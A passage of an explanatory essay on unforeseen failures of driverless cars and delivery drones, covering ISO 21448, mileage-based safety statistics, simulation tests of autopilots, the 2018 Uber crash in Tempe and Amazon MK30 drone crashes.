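# Unforeseen failures of autonomous vehicles, drones and other high-stakes automated systems, and the case for stopping to assess them

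## How autonomous systems decide, and what counts as an unanticipated consequence

An autonomous decision system is a machine that senses a situation, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each choice. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Some drones (aircraft with no pilot on board) work this way for all or part of a flight, and so do some weapons. Some of their failures surprise the people who designed the machines, the officials who approved them and the companies that run them. After such a failure, somebody has to decide whether to stop the machines while engineers look for the cause. Stopping gives the engineers time, but people lose whatever good the machines were doing. Judging that choice requires some understanding of how the machines make decisions and what it means for a harm to be unanticipated.

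### One decision, from sensor to brake

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 40 km/h past a row of parked vans when a woman steps out 20 metres ahead. Most driverless cars handle this in four steps, which *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception software detects the pedestrian in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Prediction software estimates where she will go next, since she might keep walking or notice the car and step back. Planning software works out a path that avoids her and obeys traffic law, in this case by braking hard in the lane. Control software turns that path into commands to the brakes and steering. The cycle repeats many times a second.

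Each step relies on the output of the one before, so a small early mistake can determine the outcome. Assume the car slows at 6 metres per second squared and starts braking half a second after the woman appears. It covers 5.6 metres in that half-second and another 10.3 metres while braking, and it stops about 4 metres short of her. Now assume that the perception software first mistakes her for part of the van, which delays braking by another half-second. The car now needs 21.4 metres to stop and hits her at roughly 15 km/h, even though the brakes work perfectly in both cases. Tandon and colleagues add that some newer designs replace the four steps with a single trained system, which can make it harder for engineers to say where a decision went wrong.

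A drone goes through much the same cycle, but it has no lanes or kerbs to follow and relies heavily on satellite positioning and motion sensors to locate itself. Its control software must correct for wind even to hold a position. On many drones, a person sets the route beforehand and the onboard software only flies it. The biggest difference is that a car can usually stop when something goes wrong, whereas a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air and a drone with rotors can hover only while its battery lasts. Designers therefore program a response, such as flying home, circling or landing, for a lost radio link or a low battery, and each response has its own risks for people below.

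### Who is driving, and under what conditions

Much of the confusion about "self-driving" cars comes from using the term for very different arrangements. ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), reproduces the usual six-level scale of driving automation.

| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road and responds | Who steps in when the system cannot cope | Conditions of use |
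|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | The person | The person | The person | Does not apply |
| 1: driver assistance | The person and the car share the work | The person | The person | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | The car | The person | The person | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | The car | The car | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high automation | The car | The car | The car | Limited |
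| 5: full automation | The car | The car | The car | Unlimited |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer itself along a motorway for an hour, but the driver must still watch for hazards such as a stopped lorry. Driverless taxis operate at Level 4, where passengers don't have to watch the road.

"Limited" in the last column refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. A company might allow its cars to drive only in one city, below a certain speed and when there is no heavy fog. ISO also counts the condition of the system itself, including what its sensors can perceive, so a car could leave its domain while still on a permitted street if ice covered a sensor.

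When a car cannot continue safely, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The reason, as Tandon and colleagues explain, is that a vehicle that moves less has fewer ways to hit something. This assumes that everyone nearby can adapt to a stationary vehicle, which is false when the vehicle is blocking an ambulance.

People remain involved even at the higher levels. A safety driver, usually present during testing, monitors the system from inside the vehicle and is responsible for taking over. Remote assistance staff provide information the vehicle requests or suggest a path, but don't drive it continuously. ISO's standard covers this remote help when it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard, so an analysis of the car's software alone is incomplete.

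### Why people fail to anticipate

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why people who act deliberately so often get results they did not expect. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reports that scholars almost unanimously credit this paper with starting the sociological debate on the subject. For machines, an unanticipated consequence is an effect that the people who designed, approved or ran a system did not foresee, whether or not they could have. Merton pointed out that such effects can be good, but the bad ones matter most here.

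The expectations in this definition are people's expectations. If a car hits a pedestrian because its software misjudged where the pedestrian would walk, that error alone does not make the collision unanticipated. The car's engineers may have calculated that the software would misjudge one pedestrian in ten million and accepted that rate. They would then have anticipated such a collision without knowing when it would happen or who would be hit.

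Merton traced failures of anticipation to several sources. The most obvious is ignorance, or missing knowledge. He did not treat all ignorance as a fault, because gathering knowledge takes time and energy and people often have to act before they have enough. Another source is error, in which people have relevant knowledge but reason badly from it. Typically, they assume out of habit that what worked before will work again. A company would be making this mistake if it moved its cars from a flat, dry city to a hilly, wet one and kept the old braking settings.

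He also described the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the intended result so badly that they do not consider what else might follow. A firm trying to launch before a competitor, for example, has a motive to avoid some questions. Basic values can have a similar effect without self-interest, because a person who thinks an action is simply right may see no reason to examine its results. An engineer who treats "never risk a collision" as absolute might make the car stop whenever there is any doubt, without considering what happens to the traffic behind it.

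The last source is the self-defeating prediction, where a public forecast changes the behaviour it describes. For example, a city might forecast smoother traffic because driverless cars always yield to pedestrians. Pedestrians who read this could start stepping into the road whenever they like, making traffic worse. Mica's list also includes complexity as a separate source, which is useful when studying machines because many surprises come from combining parts that engineers understood well individually.

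### Unintended, unanticipated and unforeseeable

People tend to use "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably after an accident. An unintended result is one that somebody did not aim for, while an unanticipated result is one they did not expect. Andrews illustrates the difference in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* with a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the patient to be drowsy but expects it, and so advises against driving. Crashes in a large fleet of cars are often similar, since no operator wants them but any competent operator expects some.

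Andrews reports that futurists sort consequences into anticipated and intended, anticipated and unintended, and unanticipated and unintended, and that they use their methods to try to move effects from the third group to the second. Anticipating a harm gives people the chance to prevent it, warn about it or decide that the benefit is worth it.

"Unforeseeable" is a much stronger claim. It means that nobody could have foreseen the effect with the knowledge available and reasonable effort. Investigators can show from a company's files that it did not foresee a hazard, but to show that it could not have done so, they must also judge how hard it should have looked. "Unforeseeable" seems wrong for a hazard that a week of simulation would have revealed, and more plausible for one that would have taken ten years of driving to find. ISO relies on a similar judgement when it requires manufacturers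 to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes a driver who stops paying attention because a Level 2 system seems to be working well.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Engineers sort surprises by whether something has broken. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns vehicles that behave dangerously when nothing has broken. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip.

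The cause in such cases is a functional insufficiency, and *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. The specification can be incomplete, for example if it gives the car no instructions for an uncommon road sign, or the technology can be inadequate for its task, for example if a sensor's range is too short. An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The system's poor recognition is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that made the sign look like a vehicle are the trigger. People get hurt only if the surroundings also contribute, for instance if another car is following closely.

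The standard then divides driving situations by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. This produces four groups: known and harmless, known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, unknown and harmless. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, developers should evaluate the known hazardous situations directly and modify the system where the risk is too high. For the unknown hazardous situations, developers have to argue statistically, from tests that represent real traffic, that the remaining risk is low enough. Reichenbächer and colleagues also warn that the size of a group reflects how many situations it contains, not how dangerous they are. For example, one unknown situation that kills people can matter more than a thousand that cause a gentle, unnecessary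 stop.

It is difficult to know how many hazardous situations remain unknown. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring the set of hazardous situations. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) identifies a deeper assumption, that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. However, the 2022 edition adds a clause on monitoring vehicles in use, and Reichenbächer and colleagues note that developers may have to redo the risk evaluation when new hazards are discovered.

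These categories partly overlap with Merton's. An unknown hazardous situation resembles what Merton called ignorance. His immediacy of interest has no obvious place in the grid, because it concerns people who could have known but did not want to look.

### Three test cases

The following cases are invented, and each of them strains the definitions in a different way.

In the first, a machine breaks a rule that everyone knew. The law forbids overtaking a car that has stopped at a pedestrian crossing, and the engineers put this in the specification. A driverless car misclassifies a stopped car with flashing hazard lights as parked, drives around it and hits a man on the crossing. The rule exists because people foresaw that overtaking there could kill someone, but nobody foresaw that flashing lights would lead the software to break it. Whether the accident counts as unanticipated therefore depends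 on whether one describes it by its trigger or by the type of harm. Driverless taxis that illegally passed stopped school buses raise the same difficulty.

In the second case, an engineer reports that low sun hides a red light from the cameras at a particular junction. Her managers think the problem is too rare to delay the launch, and they do not tell the regulator. Six months later a car runs the light and injures a cyclist. The managers did not expect the crash, but they knew it could happen. The regulator was surprised. Under the definition above, the company cannot call the crash unanticipated, because the engineer, who helped design the system, had foreseen it. In ISO's terms, the situation was known and hazardous from the day of her report, however rare the managers thought it was.

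In the third case, cars that are each driving correctly jam a street together. A company's routing software finds that a side street saves two minutes. Nobody notices while the company has only 20 cars in the city. The fleet then grows to 4,000, and if 5 percent of the cars choose the street in the same hour, 200 extra vehicles fill a road that normally carries 60. A fire engine gets stuck in the traffic. This differs from a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables many units at once, because here every unit is working. It also fits poorly into ISO's grid, since the standard defines a hazard by the behaviour of a vehicle and each vehicle was driving legally. The company did not anticipate the jam, but it could have done so by multiplying the fleet size by the share of cars likely to choose the street in the same hour.

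Whether a consequence was anticipated depends on whose knowledge is considered and when. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the known and unknown categories in terms of the prior knowledge "one may have", without specifying whose knowledge counts. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life. The engineer knew about the hazard before the crash and the regulator did not, but afterwards anyone who read the accident report knew about it.

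Whether someone anticipated a consequence does not settle whether they are to blame. The doctor in Andrews's example anticipated the drowsiness and did nothing wrong, because he warned the patient. The routing company may be at fault even though it anticipated nothing, because negligence, as Andrews explains, is the breach of a duty of care, and a company can breach that duty by failing to check. To assign blame, investigators need to establish what people could have found out, how much effort that would have taken and what they did with the knowledge they had. The last question is harder to avoid after a first accident, because an operator who keeps running the same cars under the same conditions can't claim to be surprised by a second.

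## Why testing before deployment leaves failures undiscovered

Before a company lets driverless cars carry passengers, it usually drives them on public roads with safety drivers, runs the software in simulated traffic and stages difficult situations on closed tracks. These tests find many faults but miss others, partly because deadly failures are rare per mile driven and partly because tests cover only the situations that testers thought of or happened to encounter.

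### How many miles rule out a rare failure

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. If a fleet has driven n miles with no deaths, engineers can ask how large p could be before that clean record becomes surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening, so the limit is the value of p that solves:

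(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After a million miles without a death, the bound is 3 deaths per million miles, about 275 times the rate for American drivers.

In 2016, *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. It started from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound down to that rate, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Paddock told Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions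 about safety. With no deaths in 10 million miles, the upper bound is still 30 per 100 million, or 27 times the human rate.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it applies only if nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths over that distance, with only a 5 percent chance of none. Even a fleet twice as safe would expect 1.5 deaths, so it would fail this test nearly four times in five. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

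Mileage is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would bring the upper bound on an autonomous vehicle's injury rate down to the human rate.

Fleets are now far larger than those Kalra and Paddock had in mind. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. A record of no deaths over that distance would give an upper bound of about 2.4 per 100 million miles, still more than twice the 2013 human rate. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take 37 weeks to cover the remaining 148 million miles needed to bring the bound down to that rate. A company can now cover the distance, but it does so by carrying passengers on public roads, which exposes them and other road users to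 any undiscovered failure in the meantime. The bound can still help an operator decide how far to expand next.

### New software and new places

The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same risk. A software update weakens that assumption, because the fleet drove most of its miles on software it no longer uses. For example, a fleet might have driven 300 million miles without a death, including 20 million on its current release. Counting every mile gives an upper bound of 1 death per 100 million miles, while counting only those on the current release gives 15 deaths per 100 million. The sensible figure is probably between the two, since most of the software usually carries over. Where it falls depends on what engineers changed and whether the change affected anything else, which mileage doesn't measure.

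Moving to a new city causes a similar problem even if the software stays the same. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, built a model that divides driving into eight states, based on whether a car is at a junction, whether it is moving faster than 15 metres per second and whether it needs to brake for a hazard. They used recordings of human traffic to estimate how often cars move between these states, and found that accident risk can vary between conditions within a single operational design domain.

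A fleet's average death rate in one city may not apply in another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on simple streets and 5 at complicated junctions. If junctions account for 5 percent of its miles, its overall rate is about 0.7, which is better than the human rate of 1.09. In a city where they account for 30 percent, the same cars would have a rate of about 1.9. A company that knew only its overall average couldn't tell whether its cars would have a lower death rate than human drivers in a new city.

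An older example comes from medicine, where a model performed worse in use than its developer had reported. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often a patient with sepsis received a higher score than a patient without it, where guessing would give 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but Wong and colleagues found 63 percent. At the alert threshold, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all stays.

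Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues then identified another weakness in how developers had measured performance. The model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53 percent when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from data that existed because doctors already suspected an infection. The alerts could still be useful. In a randomised trial in one emergency department, reported by Tarabichi and colleagues in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (2022), patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts.

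### Situations that testing never met

A death rate combines many kinds of failure, and some of them may depend on situations that the test cars never encountered. Suppose there are 100 kinds of unusual situation, such as a horse loose on a motorway or a traffic light lying on its side, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. If a company tests its cars for 5 million miles, they will meet each kind an average of 0.5 times, and the chance of never meeting a given kind is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. The company should therefore expect about 61 of the 100 kinds to remain unseen when testing ends.

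The company then launches a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The fleet meets each kind about every two and a half weeks, which makes 40 encounters a week across all 100 kinds. About 24 of those involve kinds that never came up in testing. The cars will probably handle most of them, because good software can cope with things it has not seen before. But if they mishandle only 3 of the 61 unseen kinds, the fleet will make such a mistake more than once a week. The cars and roads are the same as before launch, but the fleet covers almost as much distance in a week as the test cars did in the whole programme.

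More testing helps, but with diminishing returns. The company would need about 46 million test miles to bring the expected number of unseen kinds down to one. Real situations also vary in rarity. If another 1,000 kinds each occur once in a billion miles, about 955 of them would remain unseen after those 46 million miles, and the fleet would run into one of the 1,000 about four times a week.

The example also assumes that encountering a situation once is enough to reveal a problem. But a car might get through by luck, or a safety driver might take over before anyone finds out what the software would have done.

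### What simulation and staged scenarios add

Popov and colleagues argue that manufacturers need some basis for confidence before they have observed extensive safe driving. Simulation can provide part of that basis. Engineers can make a virtual pedestrian step out at dusk, in rain and at any distance from the car, and repeat the event thousands of times without risking anyone's life. They can also concentrate on conflicts between vehicles, which are absent from many miles of ordinary driving.

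Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, show how a car can pass an uneventful test by chance. Two cars approach the same merge point at the same speed, and they will collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If the difference is larger, a car that ignores the other will still merge without a crash, and a mileage count would record this as safe driving. Li and colleagues therefore think that the number of conflicts a car faces, and what happens in them, matters more than the distance it drives.

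Scenario tests can also mislead in the opposite direction, by creating crashes that no driver could avoid. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 simulated accidents from one automated testing tool, in which the other vehicles were responsible for 151. Another tool produced 52 accidents, but 48 were logically equivalent to the other four and differed only in details that should not have affected the car's driving. An engineer who relied on the total would greatly overestimate how many separate faults the tool had found.

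Gaps in test coverage are harder to fix. The ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so randomly chosen routes will rarely test one. Engineers can add roundabouts once they notice the gap, but they can't deliberately add a hazard that nobody has thought of. Scenarios taken from accident reports cover only hazards that have already occurred.

Some statistical methods make simulation more efficient by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic and then correcting for the difference. This is useful when engineers know roughly how common each situation is, but the correction can't account for situations they left out of the simulator.

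### Autopilots that pass a hard test and fail an easier one

Engineers often save time by testing only the most difficult version of a task. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry, for example, doesn't need to be tested with a bicycle. Li and colleagues examined whether this reasoning works for driving software by testing eight openly available autopilots in simulation. Four (Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into the Carla and LGSVL simulators) have separate modules for the different steps of driving. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are "end-to-end" AI systems that combine those steps.

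Each test involved a car driven by the autopilot, a second car approaching at the speed limit with right of way, and a stationary car further along the autopilot's route. The autopilot had to decide whether to wait or go. The researchers varied the distances to the other two cars in four settings: merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. They used each autopilot's braking and acceleration to calculate the shortest distances at which going was still safe. Every manoeuvre that is safe at those distances remains safe at longer ones, so an autopilot that passes with a short gap should also pass with a longer one.

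All four AI autopilots broke this pattern in at least one setting. Apollo was the only modular system that did.

| Autopilot | Type | Setting | Test cases failed after passing a harder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | End-to-end AI | Merging | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end AI | Changing lanes | 3.8% |
| MILE | End-to-end AI | Traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end AI | Merging | 4.2% |
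| LMDrive | End-to-end AI | Merging | 4.9% |
| Apollo | Modular | Changing lanes | 3.9% |

An earlier study by the same team, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), shows one such failure in more detail. It ran every test case five times. In one set of merging tests, with the approaching car 15 metres from the merge point, InterFuser merged safely in every run when the stationary car was between 40 and 200 metres ahead. When that car was 240 metres ahead, which should have made the task easier, one of the five runs ended in a crash. A tester who ran this case only once would have had about an 80 percent chance of missing the crash.

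More often, the autopilots failed when the choice between waiting and going was close, and they misjudged whether they had time to cross. All eight failed this way in at least two settings, and Transfuser did so in 71.5 percent of its tests at yield signs. These failures are serious, but a tester would know to look for them. A failure in an easy case is harder to find because there is no obvious reason to test that case rather than thousands of others.

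The autopilots were also inconsistent during a single manoeuvre. In one test, the Carla autopilot entered a junction at 5 metres per second, accelerated and got through safely. The researchers then started a new run partway through the same manoeuvre, with the cars at the positions and speeds they had reached by that point. This time the autopilot accelerated less and collided with the approaching car, so the first run had not shown that it could reliably complete the rest of the manoeuvre from there.

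Difficult tests can also miss basic faults. In the earlier study, InterFuser passed all 75 runs at traffic lights from a rolling start. Those runs tested whether it could clear the junction in time. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that it also drove through red lights, a fault that an ordinary test would have revealed. It may have passed the 75 runs because it ignored the lights altogether.

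These results do not give a failure rate for commercial driverless taxis, because the eight systems tested were openly available autopilots running in simulators. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the Carla simulator, which can produce different sensor data for the same situation. The team repeated each test in the earlier study for this reason. Still, the results weaken the common assumption that a system that succeeds in hard cases will also succeed in easy ones. A company that relies on this assumption needs evidence that its own software behaves consistently. Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to behave consistently from the beginning, although they find it difficult to see how anyone could guarantee this for end-to-end AI.

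### Finding failure types in deployment logs

Some failures appear only in use, so researchers are trying to learn more from the recordings that machines make. Engineers often examine these by hand, which becomes impractical with a large fleet. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes software that automates much of the work. It takes the images from shortly before and after a failure and removes near-duplicates. An AI model that handles images and text then suggests a cause, and a language model groups the suggested causes into types, such as rear-end collisions caused by following too closely. Failures that fit no group go on a separate list, which engineers can check for new types of failure.

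The researchers checked the explanations on recordings of kitchen robot failures whose causes experts had already identified. Another language model judged that the explanations matched the experts' in 76 percent of the simulated failures, but in only 57 percent of the 30 recordings of real robots. The researchers also applied the method to dashcam videos of car crashes, but had no comparable expert labels to check those results against. The high error rate on the robot recordings makes the method better suited to deciding which recordings engineers should examine first than to establishing why a particular car crashed.

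Grouping failures can help a company notice that five odd incidents in different cities have the same cause. The company can then collect more data on it or program the cars to watch for early signs. But the method needs recordings of failures, so somebody has to recognise that a failure occurred and save the data. It can help the company discover a pattern sooner after the first accident of a new type, but it cannot find that type before the first accident happens.

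## Design assumptions that fail in use, on the road and in the air

A machine can follow its design exactly and still kill someone if one of the design's assumptions is false. ISO 21448 would call this an incomplete specification. The failure can occur in everyday situations, such as a person crossing a road in the wrong place or a builder putting up a crane. Situations like these led to crashes in two American cases with unusually full records, one involving a test car that Uber was running in 2018 and the other involving Amazon's delivery drones.

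### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, pushed her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crossing. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h). It was driving itself with software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing driverless cars, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

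The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction of her path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
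| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
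| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres (350 feet) away. Under the braking limits Uber had programmed, it needed only about 41 metres to stop. It kept going because the software never recognised that she was walking across the road.

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that type of object and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already recorded it. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along the lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the history. It then treated Herzberg as a new object with no past movement, and usually as stationary. When a label lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. The label "other" had no goal attached to it.

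This design assumed that labels would settle quickly. When a label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions along with the old prediction. Discarding the prediction made sense, but the positions were measurements and were still correct. However the system labelled her, they would have shown something moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane.

A correct label might not have been enough either. The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their speed and direction, and only while it continuously labelled them a pedestrian. It never continuously labelled Herzberg as one. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

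Uber knew about jaywalkers, but its specification did not cover them. It trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented people crossing illegally, and drivers told the investigators that they routinely encountered such people while the software was driving. The company's fleet had covered this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. Its records for the previous 18 months listed 37 other crashes and incidents. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, so a manager reading the list would probably have worried about other people's driving.

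### Why the car didn't brake

Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

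After that second, the car braked as hard as its braking limits allowed if doing so could still prevent a collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and started to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds to build up, longer than the time left. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the quicker build-up that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, which is much more survivable. The best chance of avoiding the crash altogether was in the earlier seconds.

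The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for which system to obey if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on and varied how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. It did better because it braked hard straight away, which gave her time to walk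 clear.

That left the safety driver to prevent the crash. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, although people who supervise automation typically become inattentive. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected.

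Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The second sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. When Uber introduced a tablet that made logging easier, it gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. This removed a second person who could see the road and whose presence made it harder for the driver to watch television, though on paper the change only saved some clerical work.

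### Uber's halt and what changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads on 19 March 2018, the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state on 26 March, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near the Advanced Technologies Group's headquarters in Pittsburgh. It limited the cars to 25 mph and put two people in each. It was still testing only on that loop when the NTSB completed its report in November 2019.

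By then the engineers had changed most of the design choices described above. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. To make that possible, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority. Both companies had treated the two systems as incompatible, but engineers solved the problem in a few months once the crash gave them a strong enough reason to try.

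Uber also created its first separate safety department and installed cameras that sounded a chime when a driver looked away for several seconds. The company then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults it had found, but much weaker evidence about any it hadn't found, because the engineers already knew what the test would contain. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then its cars were driving at 25 mph, and the original worry was about cars driving at up to 45 mph.

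### Two drones that lost power in the air

Amazon's six-propeller MK30 drone takes off vertically, flies on wings at up to 73 mph and drops packages of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet. The drone began commercial deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, and College Station, Texas, in November 2024, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was returning to land when it cut power to all its propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). The second did the same at 183 feet, four minutes later (The Star, *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes*, 2025). RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of an NTSB record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power.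 A drone has to switch off its motors after landing, so its software needs a reliable sign that it is on the ground. A false altitude reading near zero would explain why these two switched off their motors in mid-air.

Accounts differ on the role of rain. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a reprint of the Bloomberg story that also ran in The Star, says the NTSB found that the update had made rain more likely to confuse the lidar sensors the drone used to measure its height. But FLYING writes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both accounts include the software update and the false altitude, so those are better supported than the role of rain.

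Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath called squat switches. Futurism's *Droning On* explains that the ground pushed them in when the drone landed, which confirmed that it was down. The MK30 doesn't have them, and three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said that it had found ways to replicate the switches, that the MK30 was safer than earlier models and that regulators had reviewed the design.

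The switches could add protection because they fail for different reasons than lidar does. Rain, dust or a bug in the altitude software can't push in a metal prong. A substitute that relies on the same lidar would not offer this protection, but Amazon's substitute may use something else. Nobody outside the company has shown what the switches would have done that morning. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a clearer example of reliance on a single sensor, because its software could push the nose down based on that sensor's reading alone.

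In fairness to Amazon, nobody was hurt, and it was trying out new software at a test range, which exists to find such faults.

Amazon suspended its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them in April. FLYING reports that the company gave a different reason for the suspension, that dust in the Arizona desert might be interfering with the altitude sensors. If so, the drones could get a false altitude in two separate ways, and Amazon discovered the second only after it had started delivering to customers. It kept flying at Pendleton during the suspension. The NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) records another collision there on a test flight.

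### A crane, then cables

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson about nine minutes apart. No one has reported a faulty reading in this case. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, gives the sequence. Amazon's ground crews checked the area for obstructions from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That morning they scanned at about 6:58 and found nothing. Builders raised the crane to about 197 feet between 7:30 and 8:00. The drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet.

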